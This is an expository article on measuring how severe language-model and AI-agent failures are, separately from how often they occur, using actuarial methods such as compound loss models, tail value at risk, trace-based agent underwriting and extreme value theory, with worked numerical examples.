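# Modeling how badly language models fail, separately from how often

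## Frequency, severity and tails: the basic ideas

The usual measure of a language model's reliability is its error rate, the share of queries it answers wrongly. An answer that gives a wrong publication date and one that cites an invented court ruling each count as one error. Wang (2026) uses this pair in *ERRORQUAKE* to argue that errors counted equally can differ by orders of magnitude in their consequences. The range is wider for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a formatting mistake counts the same as a deleted file in a mean success rate.

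A count of car accidents does not give the repair bill, so insurers have long modeled the number of losses and the size of each loss separately. Similarly, buyers, insurers and safety teams need more than a language model's error rate. A company that buys a model wants to know what a year of errors will cost. Its insurer needs the same figure, and must also know how much capital would cover a bad year. A safety team may care only about the chance of a single output worse than some threshold, however rare such outputs are.

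### Terms

A *failure* is a model output or action that breaks a stated standard, such as a false statement, a harmful answer or a forbidden action. The standard has to be set before failures are counted, because a rounded figure may fail one standard and pass another. *Frequency* is the number of failures per unit of use, and the error rate is the frequency per query or task.

The amount of use is called the *exposure*. According to *Basic Ratemaking*, an actuarial textbook by Werner and Modlin (2016), home insurers measure it in houses insured for a year, and US workers' compensation insurers in hundreds of dollars of payroll. For a language model, the natural units are queries, sessions or tasks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers of AI agents meter this use directly. It points out that revenue and headcount are crude measures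 of it when one firm occasionally runs an internal summarizing tool and another runs fleets of customer service agents.

*Severity* is how bad a failure is, given that it has occurred. It can be expressed as a *severity score*, which is the number a rater or classifier gives the output, or as a *loss*, which is the resulting harm measured in a unit that can be added up, usually money. An invented court ruling might get the top score on any severity scale and still cause no loss if the lawyer checks the citation before filing, but the same output can cause a large loss if the brief goes to court unchecked.

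### Expected loss, and what it leaves out

Suppose that a query ends in failure with probability p, and that failures cost m dollars on average. A query that goes well costs nothing, so the expected loss per query is

(1 − p) × 0 + p × m = p × m.

This holds for any distribution of losses that has a mean, because m is an average over failures only. Multiplying by the exposure gives the expected loss for a month or a year. Werner and Modlin give an insurance example with 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 insured units, a frequency of 5%. The claims cost a total of $300 million, or $3,000 each, so the expected loss is 5% of $3,000, or $150 per unit. Actuaries call this the pure premium.

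A system that fails once in 100 queries and loses $100 each time has the same expected loss, $1 per query, as one that fails once in 10,000 queries and loses $10,000 each time. Over 1,000 queries, the first will fail about ten times and lose about $1,000. The second has about a 90% chance of losing nothing, and otherwise will lose $10,000 or more. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". Trout and colleagues note that, for a given expected loss, an insurer must hold far more capital when the losses vary more.

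The product is nonetheless used to evaluate agents. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent violates a constraint and how severe the violations are, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Their safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the mean severity. An agent with a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks and an agent with a high-severity violation on 1% therefore both score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues credit the product to Kaplan and Garrick, who had called it misleading, but also report the two components separately. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average because they think averaging would hide rare catastrophic failures.

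### Exceedance, quantile and TVaR

Even systems with the same frequency *and* the same mean severity can have very different worst cases. Three measures make the difference visible.

The *exceedance probability* of an amount is the chance that a loss is larger than that amount. A *quantile* is the amount that corresponds to a chosen probability. For example, the 99% quantile is the loss that only one failure in 100 exceeds. Banks call this value at risk. It doesn't show how much larger the worst losses are. *Tail value at risk* (TVaR) measures this by taking the average loss in the worst given fraction of cases. It is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall.

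Suppose systems A and B each fail on 1% of queries, with a mean loss of $100 per failure. System A's losses follow an exponential distribution, and system B's follow a Pareto distribution.

| Loss per failure | System A (exponential) | System B (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $100 | $100 |
| Median | $69 | $41 |
| Chance of more than $1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 121 |
| Chance of more than $10,000 | practically nil | 1 in 10,200 |
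| 99% quantile | $461 | $900 |
| TVaR, worst 1% | $561 | $1,900 |

System B's typical failure costs less than system A's, and someone who reviewed a few dozen failures from each could well prefer system B. Over a million queries, each system has about 10,000 failures and an expected total loss of $1 million. System A will probably not produce any loss above $1,000 in those queries, while system B will produce about 83, including about one above $10,000.

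The table's figures are per failure. Per query, the 99% quantile is zero for both systems, because 99% of queries cause no loss. A quantile or TVaR is hard to interpret unless one knows whether it was calculated per failure or per query.

### Exponential and Pareto tails

For system A, the chance of a loss above x dollars is e^(−x/100). Each further $100 divides that chance by about 2.7, so the chance of a large loss quickly becomes negligible. For system B, the chance is (1 + x/100)^(−2). Far out in the tail, each doubling of the amount divides the chance by about four. This is a power-law, or Pareto, tail, and its exponent, here 2, is usually written α. A tail is *heavy* when its probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so every Pareto tail is heavy.

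The two systems also differ in how much further a loss is expected to grow once it has passed a high mark. A loss from system A that has passed $1,000 is expected to grow by another $100, the same as at the start. For system B, the expected further growth rises with the size of the loss, from $1,100 once the loss has passed $1,000 to $10,100 once it has passed $10,000.

Statisticians often describe the tail by its *tail index*, ξ, which for a Pareto tail equals 1/α. It is 0.5 for system B and zero for an exponential tail, and a negative value means that the tail has an upper limit. The tail index is also the shape parameter of the generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for losses above a high threshold. TVaR cannot replace ξ because, as *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out, TVaR captures the magnitude of a tail but not its shape, and the shape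 governs losses larger than any yet observed.

The mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. When α = 1, the chance of exceeding an amount halves each time the amount doubles. Losses between $2,000 and $4,000 are then half as likely as losses between $1,000 and $2,000, but twice as large, so both bands add the same amount to the expected loss. Every later band adds that amount again, so the sum is infinite. When α is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the sum is finite. In terms of the tail index, this condition is ξ < 1, which *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) states as the requirement for a finite tail expectation. When ξ is 1 or more, TVaR is infinite too. The variance involves squared losses, so it is finite only if ξ < 0.5. System B has ξ = 0.5, so its variance is infinite although its mean is only $100.

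Any actual set of losses has a finite average, so an infinite mean is not obvious from the data. When the mean is infinite, the average does not settle as more losses are added. With α = 0.5, the largest of n losses grows roughly as n squared and the average grows roughly in proportion to n, so ten times the data gives about ten times the average. When the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, the average converges, but slowly. With α = 1.5, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times when the variance is finite. Until the average converges, most samples understate the true mean because they contain too few of the rare large losses that raise it.

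The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) uses claims from a public property insurance fund in Wisconsin as its running example. In 2010, 403 of the fund's policyholders had at least one claim. The median of their average claims was $4,951 and the mean was $56,330, well above the third quartile of $11,900. The largest was $12,920,000. Without that one policyholder, the mean would have been about $24,300. A single loss can thus more than double an average over hundreds of cases, though one year of claims cannot establish that a mean is infinite.

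Real losses are finite, limited at least by the wealth of whoever has to pay, so an infinite mean is an idealization. But if the fitted tail has ξ of 1 or more, the expected loss depends heavily on the maximum possible loss, which the observed data provide almost no information about. Insurers normally pool many policies to make the average loss more predictable. Trout and colleagues warn that this stops working when tails are heavy enough, because one loss can exceed all the others in the portfolio combined.

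### Where the ideas come from

The idea of separating the number of losses from their size is more than a century old. In his 1903 thesis, the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg described an insurer's total claims as what mathematicians now call a compound Poisson process: claims arrive at random at some average rate, and each has a random size. Few people could follow his notation. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*, Harald Cramér turned the work into a coherent theory in monographs of 1930 and 1955, and it became known as collective risk theory. Kaplan and Garrick, who drew many of their examples from nuclear safety, defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up probabilities from the worst end gives a curve of exceedance probabilities, and they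 defined risk as that curve, not its mean. Banks adopted the actuaries' approach under Basel II, the international capital rules that made them hold reserves against operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2011) describe the method in *Analytic Loss Distributional Approach Models for Operational Risk*. A bank fits yearly counts and loss sizes separately for each type of event in each line of business, then combines them. It can adjust the counts for business growth and the sizes for inflation. Peters and colleagues chose severity distributions that allow an infinite mean because of cases like the 1995 loss that ruined Barings Bank and the €4.9 billion loss at Société Générale.

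Tail measures reached language model evaluation around 2024, when a leading machine learning conference published *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023). The paper ranked models by the TVaR of a combined quality score, where the dangerous tail is the low end. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark average, but close to last by the tail ranking. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) then introduced extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, arguing that a deployment of a million queries must account for a one-in-a-million query that may be missing from the test set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applied the theory to the worst query that a deployed model will receive. In both papers, the quantity with the tail is the probability that a query draws out a harmful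 response, not the harm the response does. Wang's study measures severity, and reports two models with the same error rate of 0.586 whose errors become rarer at clearly different speeds as the severity score rises.

It is still unclear which parts of the insurers' method carry over to model outputs. The formula for expected loss applies to any system that can fail. The rest of the method depends on conditions that insurers can often rely on: losses are measured in money, records include at least some of the large losses, claims mostly arise independently, and the risk changes slowly enough for past claims to be a guide. Model outputs, however, are usually scored on a scale with a maximum. Thousands of customers may also depend on the same model, and its developer may replace it within months.

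## The insurer's compound loss model applied to model failures

The expected loss gives the average cost of a month's failures. To find out how much a bad month could cost, an insurer needs the whole distribution of the monthly total. The compound loss model builds that distribution from the number of failures in the month, N, and the loss from each failure, X₁, X₂ and so on:

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

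N and the losses are all random, and S is zero in a month without failures.

### Mean and variance of the total

If every month had exactly n failures, the total would have a mean of n × E[X] and a variance of n × Var(X). When the number of failures also varies, the mean is

E[S] = E[N] × E[X],

which is the familiar product of frequency and mean severity. The variance gains a term:

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]².

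The Var(X) term reflects differences in the size of losses, and the Var(N) term reflects changes in their number from month to month. If every failure cost $300, Var(X) would be zero, but the total would still vary with the number of failures.

Insurers usually start by modeling the count with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that failures occur independently at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean, λ, so the variance of the total simplifies to λ × E[X²]. If a system averages 1,000 failures a month, the standard deviation of the count is only about 32. Real counts often vary more than that, for example because the mix of tasks changes. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by keeping the count Poisson within each month but letting the rate vary between months, following a gamma distribution. With mean λ, its variance is λ + λ²/r, and a smaller r means the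 rate varies more.

These formulas depend on several assumptions, most of which Shevchenko (2010) lists for bank losses in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*. The losses must be independent of one another and follow the same distribution. Their sizes must not depend on how many there are, so a month with unusually many failures does not tend to have unusually large individual losses. The process that produces failures must stay stable over the period, and the analyst must know the parameters of both distributions. A flaw that affects every customer of one model would violate independence, and a model update mid-month could violate stability.

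### Why insurers fit the two parts separately

An insurer could fit a single distribution to past monthly totals instead of modeling the number and size of losses separately, but it could then no longer adjust for growth and inflation separately, as banks do. Peters and colleagues add that a new policy limit or excess changes how much an insurer pays per loss, while a new reporting threshold changes how many losses are recorded. With separate parts, an analyst can adjust the one that has changed and keep the other. Monthly totals would also provide only 12 data points a year, regardless of how many failures occurred.

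With language models, too, frequency and severity have different causes. A better prompt might halve the error rate. Giving an agent write access to a production database makes its errors more damaging, even if it makes no more of them.

The frequency and severity parts of the model also need different data. A developer can estimate a failure rate from thousands of test tasks within a day. Financial losses appear only after deployment, sometimes months later, and usually in the customer's accounts. A company could therefore know its failure rate precisely but have only a few dozen cases from which to estimate its severity distribution.

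### Two systems with the same expected loss

Suppose that systems C and D each carry out one million tasks a month and fail on an average of one task in 1,000, or 1,000 tasks a month. The loss from each failure follows a Pareto distribution, which starts at $100 with an exponent of 1.5 for system C and at $200 with an exponent of 3 for system D.

The mean of a Pareto distribution with exponent α is α/(α − 1) times its minimum. The mean is 3 × $100 = $300 for system C and 1.5 × $200 = $300 for system D. Both systems therefore have an expected loss of $300,000 a month.

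For system D, E[X²] is 120,000, so with a Poisson count the variance of the monthly total is 1,000 × 120,000 and the standard deviation is about $11,000. If the total followed a normal distribution, it would exceed $334,000, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, in one month out of 1,000. The true one-in-1,000 figure is slightly higher because of the Pareto tail.

System C has an exponent below 2, so its variance is infinite and this method fails. Its bad months come from single large losses. The chance that a given failure costs more than $1 million is (100/1,000,000)^1.5, or one in a million. With 1,000 failures a month, about one month in 1,000 has such a loss. The other failures that month cost about $300,000 together, so the total is about $1.3 million.

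| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss | $100 | $200 |
| Pareto exponent | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mean loss per failure | $300 | $300 |
| Expected monthly total | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Standard deviation of monthly total | infinite | $11,000 |
| Loss that one failure in a million exceeds | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |
| 1-in-1,000 month, Poisson count | $1,300,000 | $335,000 |
| 1-in-1,000 month, failure rate varying by 20% | $1,320,000 | $520,000 |

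A buyer is unlikely to notice the danger by looking at the monthly bills. System C costs less than $300,000 in roughly two months out of three, and the chance of a loss above $1 million in a year is only about 1.2%.

The last row of the table replaces the Poisson count with a negative binomial one, in which the underlying failure rate has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean (r = 25). This raises system D's bad month by more than half and hardly affects system C's. Opdyke (2016), in *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions*, writes that the choice of frequency distribution has relatively little effect on extreme quantiles and that severity almost entirely determines them, which is true of system C but not of system D.

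A heavy tail also limits how much a lower error rate reduces extreme losses. Halving the number of failures halves the expected loss of both systems. The loss in a 1-in-1,000 month also falls by nearly half for system D, but by only about 40%, to $780,000, for system C. Shevchenko gives the general rule that, far enough into a heavy tail, the quantile grows in proportion to λ^ξ, where ξ is the tail index. For system C, ξ is 2/3, so halving λ reduces the $1 million that comes from the largest loss by only 37%.

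### Computing the distribution of the total

The distribution of the total loss can rarely be written as a formula. The simplest alternative is to simulate many months by drawing a number of failures for each month, drawing a loss for each failure, and adding up the losses. With 100,000 simulated months, the 100th largest total estimates the loss in a 1-in-1,000 month. Shevchenko recommends at least that many runs for this quantile. The estimate for system D would have a standard error of a few hundred dollars. For system C, the standard error would be about $67,000, or 5% of the estimate, and reducing it to 0.5% would take 100 times as many runs.

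*Panjer recursion*, which Harry Panjer published in 1981, needs no random draws. It starts by rounding losses to multiples of some unit, such as $100. Let f_j be the probability that a loss is j units and h_n the probability that the total is n units. For a Poisson count, and with no losses that round to zero,

h₀ = e^(−λ), and

h_n = (λ/n) × (1 × f₁ × h_(n−1) + 2 × f₂ × h_(n−2) + … + n × f_n × h₀).

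Suppose that a system averages one failure a month, and that each failure costs $100 with probability 0.8 and $200 with probability 0.2. The chance of a month without losses is e^(−1) = 0.368. The chance of a $100 total is 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.294. The chance of a $200 total, from either a single $200 loss or two $100 losses, is ½ × (0.8 × 0.294 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.368) = 0.191. Each step reuses the earlier probabilities, so we don't have to list every combination of losses that produces a given total. Similar recursions work for binomial and negative binomial counts.

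With 1,000 expected failures a month, the recursion would have to start from e^(−1000), a number too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Shevchenko puts the limit at about 700 expected losses. We can avoid the problem by computing the distribution for half a month, with 500 expected failures, and then combining two half months. Fourier transforms are another exact method and are often faster. According to *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009), both methods are typically a few orders of magnitude faster than simulation.

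For heavy tails, the *single-loss approximation* needs only one line:

Q(ε) ≈ q(ε/λ) + λ × E[X].

Here ε is the chance that the monthly total is above Q(ε), and ε/λ is the chance that a single loss is above q(ε/λ). With ε = 0.001 and λ = 1,000, q(ε/λ) is the loss that one failure in a million exceeds. This calculation gave $1.3 million for system C.

The approximation works because when a heavy-tailed sum is very large, one loss usually makes up most of it. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012) makes this explicit by splitting the total into its largest loss and everything else. *Keep It Real* (2017) points out that with heavy-tailed losses, the 99.9% quantile is almost independent of the small losses, which affect it slightly, through their mean and variance. A company with a system like C could therefore estimate the cost of thousands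 of minor errors in great detail and learn very little about its worst months.

For system D, the same formula gives $20,000 + $300,000 = $320,000, which is too low. With an exponent of 3 and 1,000 failures, the ordinary variation of the total is still larger than any single loss, and the normal approximation is more accurate. An analyst cannot rely on this in general. *Loss Data Analytics* warns that the size and direction of the normal approximation's error are unknown.

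The single-loss approximation also fails when ξ is close to 1, because the mean in its second term grows without limit. In Opdyke's example, with 25 losses a year and ξ = 0.995, the formula gives a 99.9% quantile of $289 million, while a simulation of a billion years gives $241 million. Opdyke corrects this by interpolating between values of ξ at a safe distance from 1. Hernández and colleagues replace the overall mean with the mean of the losses below the largest one, which is always finite.

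Errors like these matter less than mistakes in the severity distribution. If system C's exponent were 1.4 instead of 1.5, with the mean still at $300, its 1-in-1,000 month would cost about $1.95 million instead of $1.3 million. Opdyke cites a calculation that estimating a 99.9% quantile to within 10% would take 50,000 to 100,000 years of loss data, even for a fairly light-tailed severity distribution that the analyst already knows is the right one.

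### What the terms mean for a language model

Before applying the model, an analyst has to choose a unit of exposure. It must match the unit of the failure rate, because a rate per task can differ greatly from a rate per query if one task takes 50 queries. It should also track the opportunities for harm. A coding agent has many more of them in six hours of work than in fixing a typo, although each job counts as one task.

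The analyst must also decide what counts as one event. Suppose an agent corrupts a price list and a chatbot then quotes wrong prices to 500 customers. Counting each wrong answer gives hundreds of small losses, which the model would treat as independent even though they have the same cause. Counting the corrupted list as one event with one large loss fits the independence assumption better and gives a heavier severity tail. The two methods give the same expected total loss but different quantiles.

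Failures that cost nothing need consistent treatment too. If a firm's lawyers catch nine of every ten invented citations before filing, the firm can count all ten as failures, nine of them with zero loss, or count only the one that got through. The second method divides the frequency by ten and multiplies the mean severity by ten. A failure rate from a benchmark includes harmless failures, while a mean loss from insurance claims excludes them, so multiplying the two overstates the expected loss.

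Insurance contracts change the loss again. A *deductible* is the part of each loss that the customer pays first, and a *limit* is the most that the insurer will pay. With deductible d and limit M, the insurer pays

min(max(X − d, 0), M).

Suppose that d is $1,000 and M is $100,000 for each failure. System C then has about 32 failures a month that lead to a payment, and the insurer pays an average of $57,000 a month for them. System D has eight, for which the insurer pays an average of $4,000 a month. System C therefore costs the insurer about 14 times as much as System D, although both systems cause the same total loss.

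Without the limit, the insurer's expected payment for system C would be $63,000, only about 10% more. But the limit leaves the customer to bear the part of any million-dollar loss above it. System C produces a loss that exhausts the limit in about one month out of 32.

### Trace-economic underwriting

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose applying the compound loss model to AI agents, a method they call trace-economic underwriting. A *trace* is the log of an agent's tool calls and messages during a task. Their unit of exposure is an episode, which combines a customer, a task and a trace. They argue that an insurer cannot price a model in isolation, because an action that is harmless in one company's test environment could be catastrophic in another's financial system. Average assets at risk range from $2,000 to $250,000 across their four customer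 profiles.

Written rules turn each episode into an expected claim. The software first sorts the agent's actions into classes such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each action on five dimensions: how irreversible it is, how far its effects could spread, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task, and how clearly the log would link it to a loss. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data scores zero. Finally, the rules convert the scores into a claim probability, p, and combine them with the customer's assets to get a distribution for the loss, X. In the notation used above, the expected claim is

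L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(X − d, 0), M)].

The factor v lowers the claim when it is hard to prove that the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer retains. This is again frequency times mean severity, with the contract's terms included in the severity.

In one worked case, an agent repairs a date parser and then runs a migration on a production database. The estimated failure probability starts at 4.7% and stays there through six read actions. The migration raises it to 22.6%, and by the end of the task it is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice that amount. It consists of the expected loss plus 5%, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes (the tail value at risk, or TVaR), and $50 for administration.

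Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes. The mean loss ranged from $4,100 for document tasks to $501,000 for financial ones. A single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Under the single price, customers with little at risk overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

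The $569 figure is optimistic, because the simulator generated the traces from the same hidden failure probabilities that determined the correct prices. Real traces are much less informative. On 5,000 real traces of coding agents, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Accurate estimates of the expected loss were not enough to keep the simulated insurer solvent. In a separate set of simulations, premiums that included a full charge for tail value at risk (TVaR) covered claims and administrative costs 80% of the time. Premiums from a formula without that charge did so at most 4.5% of the time, but the higher premiums drove away buyers.

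In their best-known result, Xu and colleagues applied their rules to 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, and calculated what would happen if someone intervened before risky actions. Intervening only where the avoided claim exceeded the cost of review cut CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes, by 72%, to $3,069, and required intervention in 18.8% of episodes. A blanket rule covering all deletions, database actions and financial actions required intervention in 25.7% of episodes and left CVaR95 at $5,018. Better pricing alone did not reduce CVaR95, since a premium only moves a loss from one party to another.

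The dollar amounts come from fixed rules, not observed claims. The rules set both the losses in the 1,000 traces and the share of each loss that an intervention prevents, so the 72% is only as accurate as the rules. Xu and colleagues took this approach because AI agents have no history of settled claims. They chose fixed rules over a language model judge so that customers, insurers, claims adjusters and regulators could inspect and contest the labels. They checked the dollar scale against 31 public cases, mostly from neighboring fields such as data breaches and software outages, and designed the method so that insurers can later substitute real claims data.

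An audit offers some support for the rules. An expert reviewed suggested labels for 300 of the traces and accepted 295 unchanged, though seeing the suggestions first probably raised the agreement. Xu and colleagues say the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses. They present their results as evidence about which policies work better, and explicitly not as final insurance rates.

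They also restrict the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions. The more features a trace can have, the more comparable episodes an insurer needs before trace-based prices become reliable. They see no defensible limit on that number for an unrestricted general-purpose agent, and they do not consider such an agent insurable.

### Token costs: a severity on record

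*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies the compound loss model to subscriptions with a usage cap, such as those for coding assistants. Each prompt or session is an event, and its severity is what it costs the provider to serve. That cost is the number of input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) times their price, plus the same for output tokens, plus any charges for tools. The provider can compute it for every event from its own logs, without rules or claims. Gomes points out that health insurers cannot break down a medical claim in advance like this.

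The rest of the model applies with small changes. Gomes considers the Poisson distribution rarely defensible for usage counts, because the counts vary too much and many subscribers have no usage in a given month. Gomes suggests variants of the negative binomial instead. A hard cap works like a policy limit, except that it applies to the subscriber's total for the period rather than to each event.

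Most of these costs come from normal use, but the token bill can also measure the loss from a failure, as when an agent gets stuck in a loop. Xu and colleagues list a case in which a looping agent used about $47,000 worth of computing without producing any output. The bill doesn't reflect the loss when an agent deletes a customer's database, which might take only a few cents' worth of tokens.

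## Extreme value theory and how far it can extrapolate

System C's 1-in-1,000 month costs about $1.3 million because of a single loss that only one failure in a million exceeds. That calculation took the tail of the loss distribution as known. A company with a few hundred recorded losses has to estimate the tail, and has probably never seen a loss that rare. Extreme value theory extrapolates beyond the largest recorded values. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) points out that regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee about them requires extra assumptions. The main assumption here is that the far tail has a regular shape that is already visible in the largest recorded losses.

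### The two limit theorems

The first theorem is about maxima. Suppose that a company divides its losses into blocks of n and keeps only the largest loss in each block. These maxima grow with n, so they have to be shifted and rescaled before they can settle down to a fixed distribution. Fisher and Tippett (1928) and Gnedenko (1943) showed that if the rescaled maxima approach any distribution other than a single point, it belongs to one of three families. One formula covers all three. Up to a shift and a change of scale, the chance that the maximum is at most x approaches

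exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

The exponent contains the tail index, ξ. The family is called Fréchet if ξ is positive, Gumbel if it is zero (the formula then becomes exp(−e^(−x))), and Weibull if it is negative.

System A's exponential losses and system B's Pareto losses belong to different families. The loss that system A exceeds once in n failures is $100 × ln n, so multiplying n by 100 adds only $461. For system B, that loss is $100 × (√n − 1), so multiplying n by 100 makes it about ten times as large.

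The block maxima method suits records that contain only the maximum for each period, such as a river's yearly peaks. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) calls the method statistically wasteful for a list of individual losses. With monthly blocks, the method discards the second-largest loss of a bad month, even if that loss is larger than every other month's maximum.

The second theorem, which Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) proved, uses every loss above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions as the first theorem, the amount by which these losses exceed u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) as u rises:

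P(X − u > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−x/σ) if ξ is zero. The scale σ is an amount of money and depends on the threshold. The tail index is the same as in the first theorem.

| ξ | Tail | Mean and variance | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Ends at u − σ/ξ | Both finite | Uniform |
| 0 | Approaches an exponential | Both finite | Exponential (system A), normal, lognormal |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | Power law, α = 1/ξ | Both finite | System D (0.33) |
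| From 0.5 to just below 1 | Power law, α = 1/ξ | Finite mean, infinite variance | Systems B (0.5) and C (0.67) |
| 1 or more | Power law, α = 1/ξ | Both infinite | Pareto with α = 1 |

The lognormal distribution has a heavy tail, but its tail index ξ is zero. An estimate of ξ near zero therefore does not rule out a heavy tail.

The GPD keeps its form when the threshold rises. If losses above u follow a GPD with scale σ, those above a higher threshold v follow one with the same ξ and the scale σ + ξ(v − u). System B's losses follow a GPD from zero upward, with ξ = 0.5 and a scale of $50, so above $1,000 the scale is $50 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550. The mean of a GPD is σ/(1 − ξ), which gives the $1,100 of expected further loss found earlier. This stability makes extrapolation possible, because if the GPD fits at a moderate threshold, the same two numbers describe the tail at any higher one.

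### What the theorems require

The basic theorems assume that losses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. They extend to series in which large values cluster, and analysts have traditionally handled clusters by keeping only the largest value in each. Counting the corrupted price list as one event likewise reduces a cluster to a single value.

A limit must also exist. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) gives the condition for a power-law tail in losses from cyber incidents. The chance of a loss above x must equal x^(−α) times a factor that changes very slowly. Most familiar continuous distributions have a limit, but some discrete ones, including the Poisson, do not. Scores on a five-point scale also fail this requirement, because the maximum of a large enough sample is almost always five.

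The hardest condition to check is that the threshold is high enough. The theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises without limit, but Lam and Mottet note that no general result shows how high it must be for the approximation to be good. Convergence can be very slow. For example, normally distributed data have a limiting ξ of zero, but *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reports that a GPD fitted to them has a negative ξ in practice.

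### Peaks over threshold, step by step

The usual way to apply the second theorem is called *peaks over threshold*. Suppose an agent has carried out one million tasks, 200 of which caused losses above $10,000. The analyst chooses $10,000 as the threshold, subtracts it from each of the 200 losses, and fits a GPD to the results. The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the data most probable. Suppose the fit gives a scale of $10,000 and a ξ of 0.5.

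The fit covers only losses that have already passed the threshold. To get a probability per task, the analyst multiplies by the exceedance rate, k/n, which is 200 in a million:

P(loss > z) = (k/n) × (1 + ξ(z − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this equal to 1/m and solving for z gives the loss expected once in m tasks:

z = u + (σ/ξ) × ((m × k/n)^ξ − 1).

For 100 million tasks, m × k/n is 20,000, the number of losses above $10,000 expected in that much use. Its square root is 141.4, so

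z = $10,000 + $20,000 × 140.4 = $2.8 million.

We can check this by putting $2.8 million back into the first formula. One in 20,000 of the losses above $10,000 exceeds $2.8 million, and 0.0002/20,000 is one in 100 million.

"Once" is an average, so the chance of at least one such loss in the next 100 million tasks is about 63%. Losses above $2.8 million average $5.6 million, which is the tail value at risk at that level.

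The estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k in large samples, according to Belzile and Davison. Here that is 1.5/√200, or 0.11, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The table shows the effect of this uncertainty in ξ if the scale stays at $10,000.

| Loss exceeded once in | ξ = 0.3 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tasks | $140,000 | $273,000 | $579,000 |
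| 10 million tasks | $303,000 | $884,000 | $2.9 million |
| 100 million tasks | $627,000 | $2.8 million | $14.6 million |

The highest figure is about four times the lowest at one million tasks, the amount of use already observed, and 23 times the lowest at 100 million. Holding the scale fixed exaggerates the spread slightly, because a higher ξ usually comes with a smaller fitted scale. Allowing for this, the range at 100 million tasks is about $0.7 million to $13 million. Tail value at risk is even less certain, ranging from $0.9 million to $49 million with the scale fixed.

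The relative error of an extrapolated quantile is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the extrapolation factor (here m × k/n), divided by the square root of the number of exceedances. *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) gives this rate for the standard case. Extrapolating to 100 million tasks instead of one million raises the logarithm from 5.3 to 9.9. Keeping the same relative error would take about 3.5 times as many exceedances, and so records from about 3.5 million tasks.

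The exceedance rate can be wrong too. The calculation assumes that the company recorded every loss above $10,000. Malavasi and colleagues started with 132,126 cyber incidents, but only 3,792 had both a loss amount and the company details they needed. Unrecorded losses make the estimated rate too low. They also bias the estimate of ξ if they differ from the recorded ones, as they would if companies hid their worst losses.

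### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low brings ordinary losses into the fit and biases it. Suppose most losses between $1,000 and $10,000 come from staff time spent on repairs, while larger ones come from lost customer data. With a threshold of $1,000, the estimate of ξ would mostly reflect the cost of staff time.

Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer losses to fit. In the worked example, a threshold of $50,000 would leave about 22 of the 200. The standard error of ξ would rise to 0.32, and a 95% interval around 0.5 would run from about −0.1 to 1.1. That range includes both a tail with an upper limit and a tail with an infinite mean.

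In *Extremal Analysis of Flooding Risk and Management*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2021) analyzed 94 losses from major floods in China. They set the threshold at the 70% quantile, which left about 28 losses above it. They estimated ξ at −0.32, which would put the largest possible loss near 102 billion yuan. But the confidence interval ran from −0.78 to 0.13, so the data could not establish whether losses had an upper limit.

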